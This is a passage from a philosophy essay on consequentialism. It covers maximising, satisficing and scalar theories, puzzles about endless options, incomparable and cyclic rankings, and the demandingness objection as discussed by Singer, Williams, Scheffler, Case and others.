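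By the maximising standard every wish is therefore wrong, and wishing for a million pieces is as wrong as wishing for one. Some maximisers say instead that a person ought to choose the best option, but then they give the hero no instruction. Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, shows how serious this problem is with a case he credits to Blake Barley. You can set a dial to any number from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 or 1 brings disaster, and between them a higher setting is always better. Because no setting is best, the instruction to choose the best doesn't even rule out the two disasters.

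### Satisficing without a best option

This case seems to favour satisficing, but only if some wish can reach the threshold for a good enough outcome. If the threshold is 0.9, the hero acts rightly by naming ten or any larger number. If it is 1, no wish reaches it, a point Bradley credits to Gustaf Arrhenius. To deal with emergencies, Bradley's absolute-level formula also counts the best available act as right, but this case has no best act.

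The satisficing formulas that refer to the best outcome have a different problem, since "no more than 0.15 short of the best" means nothing if there is no best. We can repair this formula by measuring from the *least upper bound*, the smallest number that no available outcome exceeds. In the hero's case this is 1, although no wish achieves it. The threshold is then 0.85, and every wish from seven pieces upwards meets it. The same repair works for a formula that asks for a fraction of the distance from the worst outcome to the best.

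The requirement to bring about the best outcome fails if the value of the available outcomes has no upper bound. Muñoz mentions a case of Christoph Fehige's in which John can relieve *n* people of starvation by speaking the name of *n*. If we value the outcome at *n*, and there is no limit to the number of people who need help, John falls infinitely far short whichever number he names.

| Rule | Outcome worth 1 − 1/*n* | Outcome worth *n* |
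|---|---|---|
| Maximising | every choice wrong | every choice wrong |
| At least 0.9 | right from *n* = 10 | right from *n* = 1 |
| At least 1 | every choice wrong | right from *n* = 1 |
| Within 0.15 of the best | undefined | undefined |
| Within 0.15 of the least upper bound | right from *n* = 7 | undefined |

An absolute level still gives John a permissible choice, but the result is hard to accept. If saving 50 people is good enough, he may say "fifty" and leave everyone else to starve, even though "a million" would be no harder to say. Bradley's objection about preventing good for no reason seems at least as strong here as with the man on the couch.

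The later versions of satisficing were designed to avoid that objection, but they face the same difficulty as maximising. John could always name a larger number without any sacrifice, so no number meets Turri's condition. If all the numbers are equally easy to say, Chappell's and Weber's formulas also rule out every number. Scheffler's prerogative doesn't help John either, because he has no sacrifice to avoid. Defenders of these views, like maximisers, have to explain what to do when an equally easy and better option is always available.

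Scalar consequentialists have the least trouble, because they only rank acts as better or worse and don't say which is right. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, end up close to their view, although they are writing about rational choice, not morality. They imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life has an upper bound, they think we can at least offer the vague advice to pick a large number. If it has none, they think even this advice needs an arbitrary threshold, and that we should make do with a ranking, on which asking for two years is better than asking for one, and so on. The ranking doesn't settle which lifespan to choose. But you can choose one without a reason for picking exactly that number, just as an ass between two equally attractive bales of hay can eat one of them.

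### What maximisers can say about endless options

One reply is that nobody has infinitely many options. The hero has to finish saying his number before he dies, so there are only so many numbers he can name. A finite set of outcomes always has at least one that ranks highest, provided that we can compare every pair and the comparisons don't run in a circle. Brown's proof that consequentialist theories never produce moral dilemmas covered only finite sets. Arntzenius and colleagues call restricting decision theory in this way a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort. The restriction is easier to defend in ethics, where we mainly want to know what people should do. Still, Moore thought the maximiser's principle was self-evident, and that is less impressive if it holds only when the options are finite.

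A maximiser can also accept that the hero can't act rightly. This is consistent, and she can add that some wishes are much worse than others and that nobody should blame him for naming a billion. But moral dilemmas usually involve conflicting claims, such as promises to two people when we can keep only one, and the hero faces no such conflict. If the wish-giver had capped the offer at a billion pieces, a billion would have been the right answer, and it's strange that removing the cap should leave him with none.

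The maximiser's most promising reply is to weaken her formula for these cases only. She could say that people must do the best when there is a best, and otherwise must come close to the bound, or do a great deal of good if there is no bound. How close and how much would be vague. She would then use a satisficer's rule here without accepting the satisficer's reason for it, since the hero falls short because he has to, not because he has enough. Tucker says many philosophers accept the lack of a best option as one motive for submaximising. So endless options refute the claim that only the best is ever right, but they don't show that the relief worker may make the delivery when she knows the night drive is better, because one of her four options ranks first.

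### Waiting for a better day

Sometimes the endless options are dates for acting. John Pollock introduced a well-known example in a 1983 paper, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, whereas ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad. Drinking EverBetter Wine on any date is worse than drinking it later, and never drinking it is presumably worst of all.

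Landesman (1995), in *When to terminate a charitable trust?*, poses a more realistic version of this problem for utilitarians. The trust's money earns compound interest and there will still be people in need later, so whatever date the trustees choose for spending it, they could have helped more people by choosing a later one. *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same problem about whether to give now or invest and give later.

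The risk of losing a trust solves the problem only if it outweighs the trust's growth. If a fund grows by 5 percent a year and has a 2 percent chance each year of being lost, its expected size is still multiplied by 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03, every year. But the growth can't last forever, since at some point there will be nobody left to help or nothing left to invest in. So there is probably a best date to spend the fund, though it could be so remote that a maximiser would be reluctant to recommend it.

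The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) distinguishes a single choice among infinitely many options from an infinite series of choices with a few options each. The owner of the wine faces the first kind of choice if she has to fix a date now, and the second if she decides every evening whether to open the bottle. Every evening, it is better to wait one more day, provided that she will then drink the wine, but if she reasons like this every time, she never drinks it.

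Arntzenius and colleagues tell a grimmer story, in which God offers a man in Purgatory two extra days in Heaven if he will first spend a day in Hell. God repeats the offer at the end of each day, and the man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. They think his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Similarly, if the owner of the wine knows that she'll wait every later evening, she can only drink a good bottle now or never drink it, so she should open it now.

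A harder case from Arntzenius and colleagues involves no such mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She may eat whatever she takes, but she'll be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. If she is sure that her choice about one piece won't influence her choices about the others, taking each piece is better than refusing it, whatever she does about the rest. So she takes them all and is expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she has been perfectly rational throughout, but she can't bind herself in advance, for example by committing to the first million pieces and no more.

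Here each choice does have a best option, but taking the best option every time leads to disaster. A maximiser can use Railton's distinction to say that the best policy for Eve is one that will sometimes lead her to refuse a piece she would do better to take. That seems right, but there is no best policy either, since committing herself to a million and one pieces would be better than committing herself to a million. *Infinity in ethics* (Vallentyne and Rubio 2019) treats both kinds of puzzle as cases where standard rules such as maximising conflict with other plausible principles.

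### Outcomes that neither beat nor equal each other

A short list of options can also lack a best one, if the ranking has gaps. Gray's lecture slides *Optimization and Maximization* use three options: saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a larger sum. Suppose someone thinks that the larger prize is better than the smaller one, but that saving the life is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either prize. Which option should she choose?

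In 1997 Amartya Sen distinguished optimal options from maximal ones. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other option is better. In Gray's example, nothing is optimal. The life and the larger prize are both maximal, because no option is better than either, but the smaller prize is not. Sen's *Reason and Justice*, the text of a 2016 lecture, rejects the belief that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until we have found an optimal option. Reasoning can properly end with a maximal one.

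Maximisers can deal with gaps in the ranking by wording their theory carefully. Their usual formula requires only a maximal option, so the person in the example may save the life or take the larger prize. Some statements of the theory require more. The argument adapted from Foot concludes that we must choose an act whose consequences are at least as good as those of every alternative, and there may be no such act where the ranking has gaps. But its main premise is only that we may never choose the worse over the better, which supports the weaker conclusion that we must choose a maximal option.

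An aid agency can build a clinic in one village or a school in another, and after careful thought its staff judge neither better. The two don't seem equally good either. If they were, adding a box of pencils to the school would make it better than the clinic, but the staff would probably still be undecided.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang proposed that such options may be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She also argued against calling them incomparable. Applied to the agency, her argument starts with a school with no roof, which is clearly worse than the clinic. We improve it in many tiny steps until it is the school the agency could build. It would be odd if one tiny step, such as a coat of paint, made the school and the clinic incomparable.

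A maximiser may suspect that one project is better and that the staff can't tell which. That is often true, and a box of pencils is too small a difference to settle a large uncertainty. But if the projects really are on a par or incomparable, she can say in both cases that the agency may build either one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incomparable values allow consequentialists to recognise irresolvable moral dilemmas. Someone who can save only one of her two children may feel that whatever she does is wrong. If an act must be optimal to be right, both choices are indeed wrong. If it only has to be maximal, she may save either child, and her grief doesn't show that she did wrong. The second verdict seems more humane, and it is certainly the right one about the clinic and the school.

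Gaps in the ranking cause trouble over a series of choices. Suppose the agency plans the school with pencils, switches to the clinic, and later switches to the school without pencils, when the original plan is no longer available. Neither switch is to a worse plan than the one it replaces, yet the agency ends up with a worse plan than it started with. If the agency had foreseen both switches, a maximiser could have told it to reject the sequence. But she can't object when the second switch comes, because she judges an act by the alternatives still open.

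A ranking with many gaps also forbids very little. If we couldn't compare harm to the relief worker with food for the village, both the delivery and the night drive could be maximal. She would have the freedom satisficers wanted to give her, even though the theory still required her to maximise. So a maximiser who appeals to gaps whenever a comparison is difficult may have a theory that is maximising only in name.

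### Rankings that run in a circle

Suppose you must give $20 to one of 26 charities, and that A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z, but Z is better than A. Muñoz, who uses this example, doubts that such a ranking is possible, but he gives an argument for it from Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels. Charity Z gives 10 people 260 units of benefit each, a total of 2,600. Charity Y gives 20 people 250 units each, a total of 5,000, and it seems better to help twice as many people almost as much. Suppose every step from Z to A is like this, with slightly less for each person and enough extra people to make the total larger, until charity A gives a huge crowd 10 units each. Many people think it better to help ten people enormously than to give each person in a crowd very little, which would make Z better than A.

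No option here is optimal or maximal, so a maximiser must say that every donation is wrong. Trying to improve on a choice doesn't help here the way it did with the gold pieces, where a larger number was always a real gain. If you start with Z and keep switching to a better option, you reach A, which is worse than Z.

Satisficers and scalar consequentialists are in no better position. A satisficer with a fixed threshold needs to give each outcome a value, which is impossible when the ranking is cyclic, because no set of numbers can have each one larger than the next and the last larger than the first. Norcross can still say that A is better than B and that Z is better than A, but he can no longer place all the acts on a single scale from better to worse.

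Most maximisers will deny that circles are possible. "Taller than" and "heavier than" can't form a circle, and many philosophers think that "better than" can't either. A classical utilitarian denies it because she ranks the charities by their totals, which puts A first. She therefore has to prefer tiny benefits for a crowd to enormous ones for ten people. Anyone who rejects that result has to say which step from Z to A was not an improvement, though every step looked like one. Both positions are hard to accept, but each is easier to believe than that Z is better than A and also worse than something worse than A.

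If circles are possible after all, one could try a weaker formula, on which an act is wrong if and only if some alternative is better and no chain of "better than" leads from the act back to that alternative. Z is better than A, but A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on to Z, so giving to A is permissible. The same goes for the other 25 gifts. If we add a charity that wastes money on lavish fundraisers and is worse than all the others, giving to it is wrong, as it should be.

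Muñoz raises another problem for this formula by adding an option A+, which is giving to A and also doing a little volunteering for it. A+ is better than A, but Z is still better than A+. A chain now leads from A through the alphabet to Z and on to A+, so the formula permits A, even though A+ is the same gift with something good added. A maximiser will want to forbid A. But if she forbids it simply because A+ beats it, she must also forbid A+ because Z beats it, and so on until every gift is wrong again.

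## Whether giving up maximising makes morality less demanding

People often give up maximising because it seems too demanding, and rarely because of endless options or circular rankings. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, points out that a maximising theory sets no limit on the sacrifices it can require, although the agent's own well-being counts too. According to Tanyi, in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, the *demandingness objection* combines this complaint with the claim that an adequate morality can't make excessive demands. Satisficing and scalar consequentialism both look like obvious ways to make morality less demanding.

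### Famine and integrity

In November 1971, when at least nine million people from East Bengal were destitute refugees, Peter Singer gave the best-known argument that morality demands a great deal of us. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) starts from the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten thousand miles away, or whether millions of other people could help too.

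Singer's principle requires little when saving a child only means getting our clothes muddy, but it applies again after every gift. Singer concludes that we should keep giving until another gift would cause us or our dependents as much suffering as it would relieve, which would leave us almost as poor as the refugees. He also offers a more moderate principle, on which we must prevent very bad things unless we would have to sacrifice something morally significant. He thinks even this would require people in rich countries to give away so much that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear. Some object that hardly anyone judges people this way, but Singer replies that this has no bearing on whether he is right.

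Someone who gives up maximising still has to answer Singer's argument, because it doesn't depend on maximising. His principle is mainly about preventing bad things, and he allows that someone might think it good but not obligatory to make people as happy as possible. In a world without famines or similar disasters, his principle would require much less than maximising does. But he thinks that in the actual world it requires us to work full time to relieve suffering.

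Bernard Williams had a different complaint, which he made in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 debate with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. He describes George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory offers George a job developing them, and if he refuses, someone keener will take it. Williams also describes Jim, a botanist who comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain will let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself.

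A utilitarian will probably tell both men to accept. Williams thinks this is wrong about George but probably right about Jim. He also objects that the utilitarian treats the commitments around which people build their lives as some satisfactions among many. George is supposed to step aside from his own commitments whenever other people's projects change the total, and Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

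Tanyi points out that a theory could ask for very little and still have this fault. Suppose a satisficer lets George refuse the job because the outcome is good enough. This is the verdict Williams wanted, but the satisficer still counts George's opposition to the weapons only as one part of the outcome's total value. If the outcome of refusing were not good enough, George would have to take the job.

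### A bar in the wrong place

Requiring a good enough outcome instead of the best one can't make morality more demanding, but it may not make it less demanding for the people who face the largest sacrifices. Suppose an outcome worth 60 is good enough. Nora can reach 60 only by selling her house and abandoning her career, which would leave her 50 worse off. She could reach 55 by giving away a tenth of her income, which would leave her 5 worse off. Felix works for a foundation and has to approve one of two grants, and his choice makes no difference to his own life. All the values in the table are net of these losses, and the last column applies Scheffler's prerogative, which lets agents give extra weight to their own sacrifices.

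| Act | Value | Cost to the agent | Maximising | Bar at 60 | Prerogative, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora sells her house | 60 | 50 | right | right | right |
| Nora gives a tenth | 55 | 5 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Nora gives nothing | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Felix approves the larger grant | 1,000 | 0 | right | right | right |
| Felix approves the smaller grant | 60 | 0 | wrong | right | wrong |

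Satisficing, like maximising, requires Nora to ruin herself for a gain of 5. It relaxes the standard only for Felix, who could do far more good without giving up anything. Lowering the threshold to 55 would free Nora, but she would still have to sell her house if the smaller gift were worth 54.

Nora has to do more if other people don't do their share. Suppose twelve donors could each add 5 to the value of the outcome. If the other eleven do so, she has to add only 5 to reach 60. If none of them does, she has to add all 60 herself, if she can. Tanyi reports Liam Murphy's view that the real problem with consequentialism is the unfairness of making people pick up the slack for others. Singer sees no unfairness here. He considers the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough, and answers that not everyone will give £5. Under an absolute bar, too,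 people have to do more when others do less.

If the world is so bad that Nora can't reach the bar, Bradley's version of the absolute bar counts only the best available act as right, so she has to do exactly what a maximiser would require. At the other extreme, Portmore imagines a utopia in *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism* where everyone is well off and extremely happy. He owns a spare laptop that he uses only when travelling, and someone with four computers would enjoy it slightly more than he does. Utilitarianism requires him to hand it over, which is a small sacrifice but seems a ridiculous demand. A satisficer can let him keep it, since things are surely good enough already. So an absolute bar gives people the most relief in utopia and may give them none during a famine.

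In *The Demands of Consequentialism*, Mulgan (1994) examined Slote's theory, Scheffler's and several others, and concluded that none adequately answers the demandingness objection.

### Requirements and reasons

In the table, a theory counts as demanding if the acts it requires are burdensome. Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, calls this the *requirements view*. He prefers the *reasons view*, on which a theory is demanding if it implies that we have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. He compares a moral requirement to an onerous law that everyone agrees is useless and that nobody enforces or has bothered to repeal. The law requires a lot, but it's hard to see why anyone would worry about it. Moral requirements seem to worry us because we think they give us strong reasons.

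If Case is right, dropping requirements may change very little. Norcross answers the charge that scalar consequentialism is too lax by saying that the badness of an outcome gives us as much reason to avoid it as the wrongness of producing it would. Case argues that this answer brings back the original objection:

1. Our reason not to kill someone for money is as strong on the scalar theory as on the maximising one.
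2. On the maximising theory, that reason is decisive.
3. So it is decisive on the scalar theory too.
4. On the scalar theory, our reason to give everything we can spare to famine relief is just as strong.
5. So that reason is decisive as well.

Step 4 depends on the figures, but it is easy to find some that fit. Suppose that a life is worth 100 and that a murderer would gain 10 by taking one. Refraining is then 90 better than killing. If a donor could save a life by giving away all her disposable income, and would lose 10 by doing so, giving would also be 90 better than not giving. A scalar consequentialist who thinks that a difference of 90 is decisive in the first case has to think so in the second.

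Case argues that satisficers rank acts as scalar consequentialists do, and differ only in calling some low-ranked acts "wrong" instead of "very bad". If both terms imply equally strong reasons against an act, neither theory is more demanding than the other.

Norcross can reply by asking what critics think utilitarianism is too demanding *for*. Someone who finds mountain climbing too demanding can read about it instead, but we can't choose a morality that way. Critics must therefore mean that morality doesn't require such sacrifices, and Norcross agrees, because he thinks morality makes no demands at all. This is a good answer to people who object that they do nothing wrong by keeping some of their income, most of whom would admit that giving more would be better. It doesn't answer someone who denies that she has most reason to give so much. Norcross could tell her that other reasons sometimes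 outweigh moral ones, but as Case points out, a maximiser could tell her that too.

Satisficers can instead reply, as Tucker suggests, that once an outcome is good enough, the extra good in a better one justifies choosing it but doesn't require it. Someone who has done enough then has no decisive reason to do more, so satisficing can be less demanding even if we judge demandingness by reasons. Case allows for this, since he claims only that satisficing needs further, controversial assumptions to be less demanding. But Tucker's suggestion also means that Felix has no decisive reason to approve the larger grant, and it doesn't reduce what morality demands of Nora, who hasn't yet done enough.

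### Too many demands or none

Case's comparison with the useless law raises a question that Hurley (2006) had already asked in the title of *Does consequentialism make too many demands, or none at all?* Consequentialists offer a standard for right acts, but if people lack decisive reason to meet it, it isn't clear that the standard demands anything of them.

Hurley developed the problem in his book *Beyond Consequentialism*. E-International Relations' *Beyond Consequentialism*, a review of the book, explains that it turns on three claims:

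- People have decisive reasons to do what morality requires.
- People's own concerns sometimes give them sufficient reason not to bring about the best outcome.
- An act is right if and only if it leads to the best outcome.

Suppose a mother can spend the afternoon helping either her own child or two children down the street, and helping the two would be better overall. The third claim implies that morality requires her to help the two, and the first implies that she has decisive reason to do so. But if the second claim applies here, she has sufficient reason to help her own child, so the three claims can't all be true.

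Many consequentialists would give up the first. They can then keep their strict standard and accept that the mother has good reason to fall short of it, but they can't also rely on the ordinary belief that moral requirements settle what to do. In *Beyond Consequentialism*, also a review of the book, Kumar (2012) notes that consequentialists are willing to revise ordinary morality in many other ways, so they need an argument for keeping this belief.

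In *Two Senses of Moral Verdict and Moral Overridingness*, Hurley finds this gap in Singer's work. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer argued that affluent people morally ought to give away a great deal. But he also thought that reasons for action depend on what a person wants, so he hadn't shown that every affluent person has decisive reason to give. In a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he argued instead that the impartial point of view is also the rational one. That position makes real demands on the mother, and its defenders have to persuade her that her special concern for her own child gives her no sufficient reason to help him first.

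Portmore uses the same gap to argue against utilitarianism. He calls a theory *unreasonably* demanding if it requires sacrifices that people don't have decisive reason to make, and *erroneously* demanding if it requires sacrifices that morality doesn't. A person presumably lacks decisive reason to kill himself to increase total happiness by the smallest possible amount. According to Portmore, Sidgwick and Singer could accept that utilitarianism is unreasonably demanding and still think it true. People who accept *moral rationalism*, the view that morality can require only what we have decisive reason to do, must conclude that utilitarianism is false.

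Satisficers face the same problem with Nora, who seems to have good reason not to sell her house for a gain of 5. Moral rationalists will therefore reject this kind of satisficing too.

### Blame and advice

In his 2025 article on satisficing, Weber interprets the demandingness objection as being about moral permissibility rather than what we have most reason to do overall. He connects permissibility with blame, so on his reading the complaint is that utilitarians would blame people for refusing sacrifices that nobody could fairly expect of them. A utilitarian can then count fewer acts as wrong and still hold that people always have most reason to do what is best, much as Chappell does.

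Weber has two main reasons for reading the objection this way. If it were about overall reasons, critics would first have to show that an impartial ranking doesn't settle what we have most reason to do. Once they had shown that, the appeal to demandingness would add nothing. A utilitarian also couldn't accept the objection without giving up the central idea of her theory.

Case is suspicious of appeals to blame. He imagines two theories that agree about all of Sam's reasons for doing something, and about how useful it would be to blame him if he didn't, but disagree about whether he would deserve the blame. Case doubts that the theory on which Sam deserves it is more demanding. If deserving blame were a burden, Case argues, Sam would have an extra reason to avoid it, and the two theories would no longer agree about his reasons.

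This seems too quick. We accuse someone if we tell her that she deserves blame for keeping her savings, but not if we say only that it would have been better to give them away. She may reasonably care about that difference even if it doesn't affect her other reasons. But Weber's reading protects her only from the accusation. If she asks what to do with her savings, his utilitarian still has to say that she has most reason to give them away, and this may be what she found too demanding.

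### Letting the cost count

If permission to do less than the best depends on the agent's own sacrifice, Nora's case differs from Felix's. With M at 3, Scheffler's prerogative lets Nora make the smaller gift, because selling her house would add only 5 units of good for an extra sacrifice of 45. It doesn't let Felix approve the smaller grant, because approving the larger one requires no sacrifice from him. Weber's ratio of extra good to extra burden gives the same verdicts for any threshold between about 0.11 and 11.

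As with Turri's condition, the values of the outcomes alone no longer determine which acts are right, since it matters that the burden falls on Nora rather than someone else. Scheffler accepts this because he thinks the agent's own point of view matters independently of the impartial ranking.

These options also set no fixed limit on what morality can require. Weber considers a donor who can save one life for every €50 she gives. If the first gift is worth making, and each later one saves another life for the same sacrifice, she must make them all. Ulla Wessels suggested a "bulk discount", under which people who have already given a lot would have to give more only if it did more good relative to their sacrifice. Weber thinks this is unnecessary, because each €50 matters more to the donor as her money runs out.

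That is true, but she may have to give a great deal before it makes a difference. Suppose again that a life is worth 100 and that M is 3. If giving the next €50 would make her worse off by *c*, it would make things better overall by 100 − *c*. She may stop only when this is no more than 3*c*, so she must go on until *c* reaches 25, a quarter of the value of a life. If M were 99, she could stop when *c* reached 1. Since Scheffler leaves M open, his theory could be almost as demanding as Singer's or hardly demanding at all.

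If we let Nora keep something, someone else goes without. Tanyi reports David Sobel's argument that the demandingness objection counts the costs a theory *requires* agents to bear but ignores the costs it *permits* others to suffer. If the relief worker may stay at home because the journey is too hard, the villagers go hungry, and they may find this morality demanding too. People who think required costs matter more have already rejected consequentialism on this point, so the objection can't be their reason for rejecting it.

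Williams might not be satisfied either. He thought it a mistake to discount people's deepest commitments or to reach a decision by "merely adding them in". Multiplying George's sacrifice by 3 makes it more likely that he is permitted to refuse the job, but that still depends on a calculation.

Giving up consequentialism wouldn't necessarily make morality less demanding, because constraints can be demanding too. Weber imagines being lost in the mountains and able to alert the rescue service only by burning someone else's belongings. A strict rule against destroying other people's property would require him to stay lost. A deontologist who finds this too demanding also has to weigh what the agent would lose, in this case against another person's rights.
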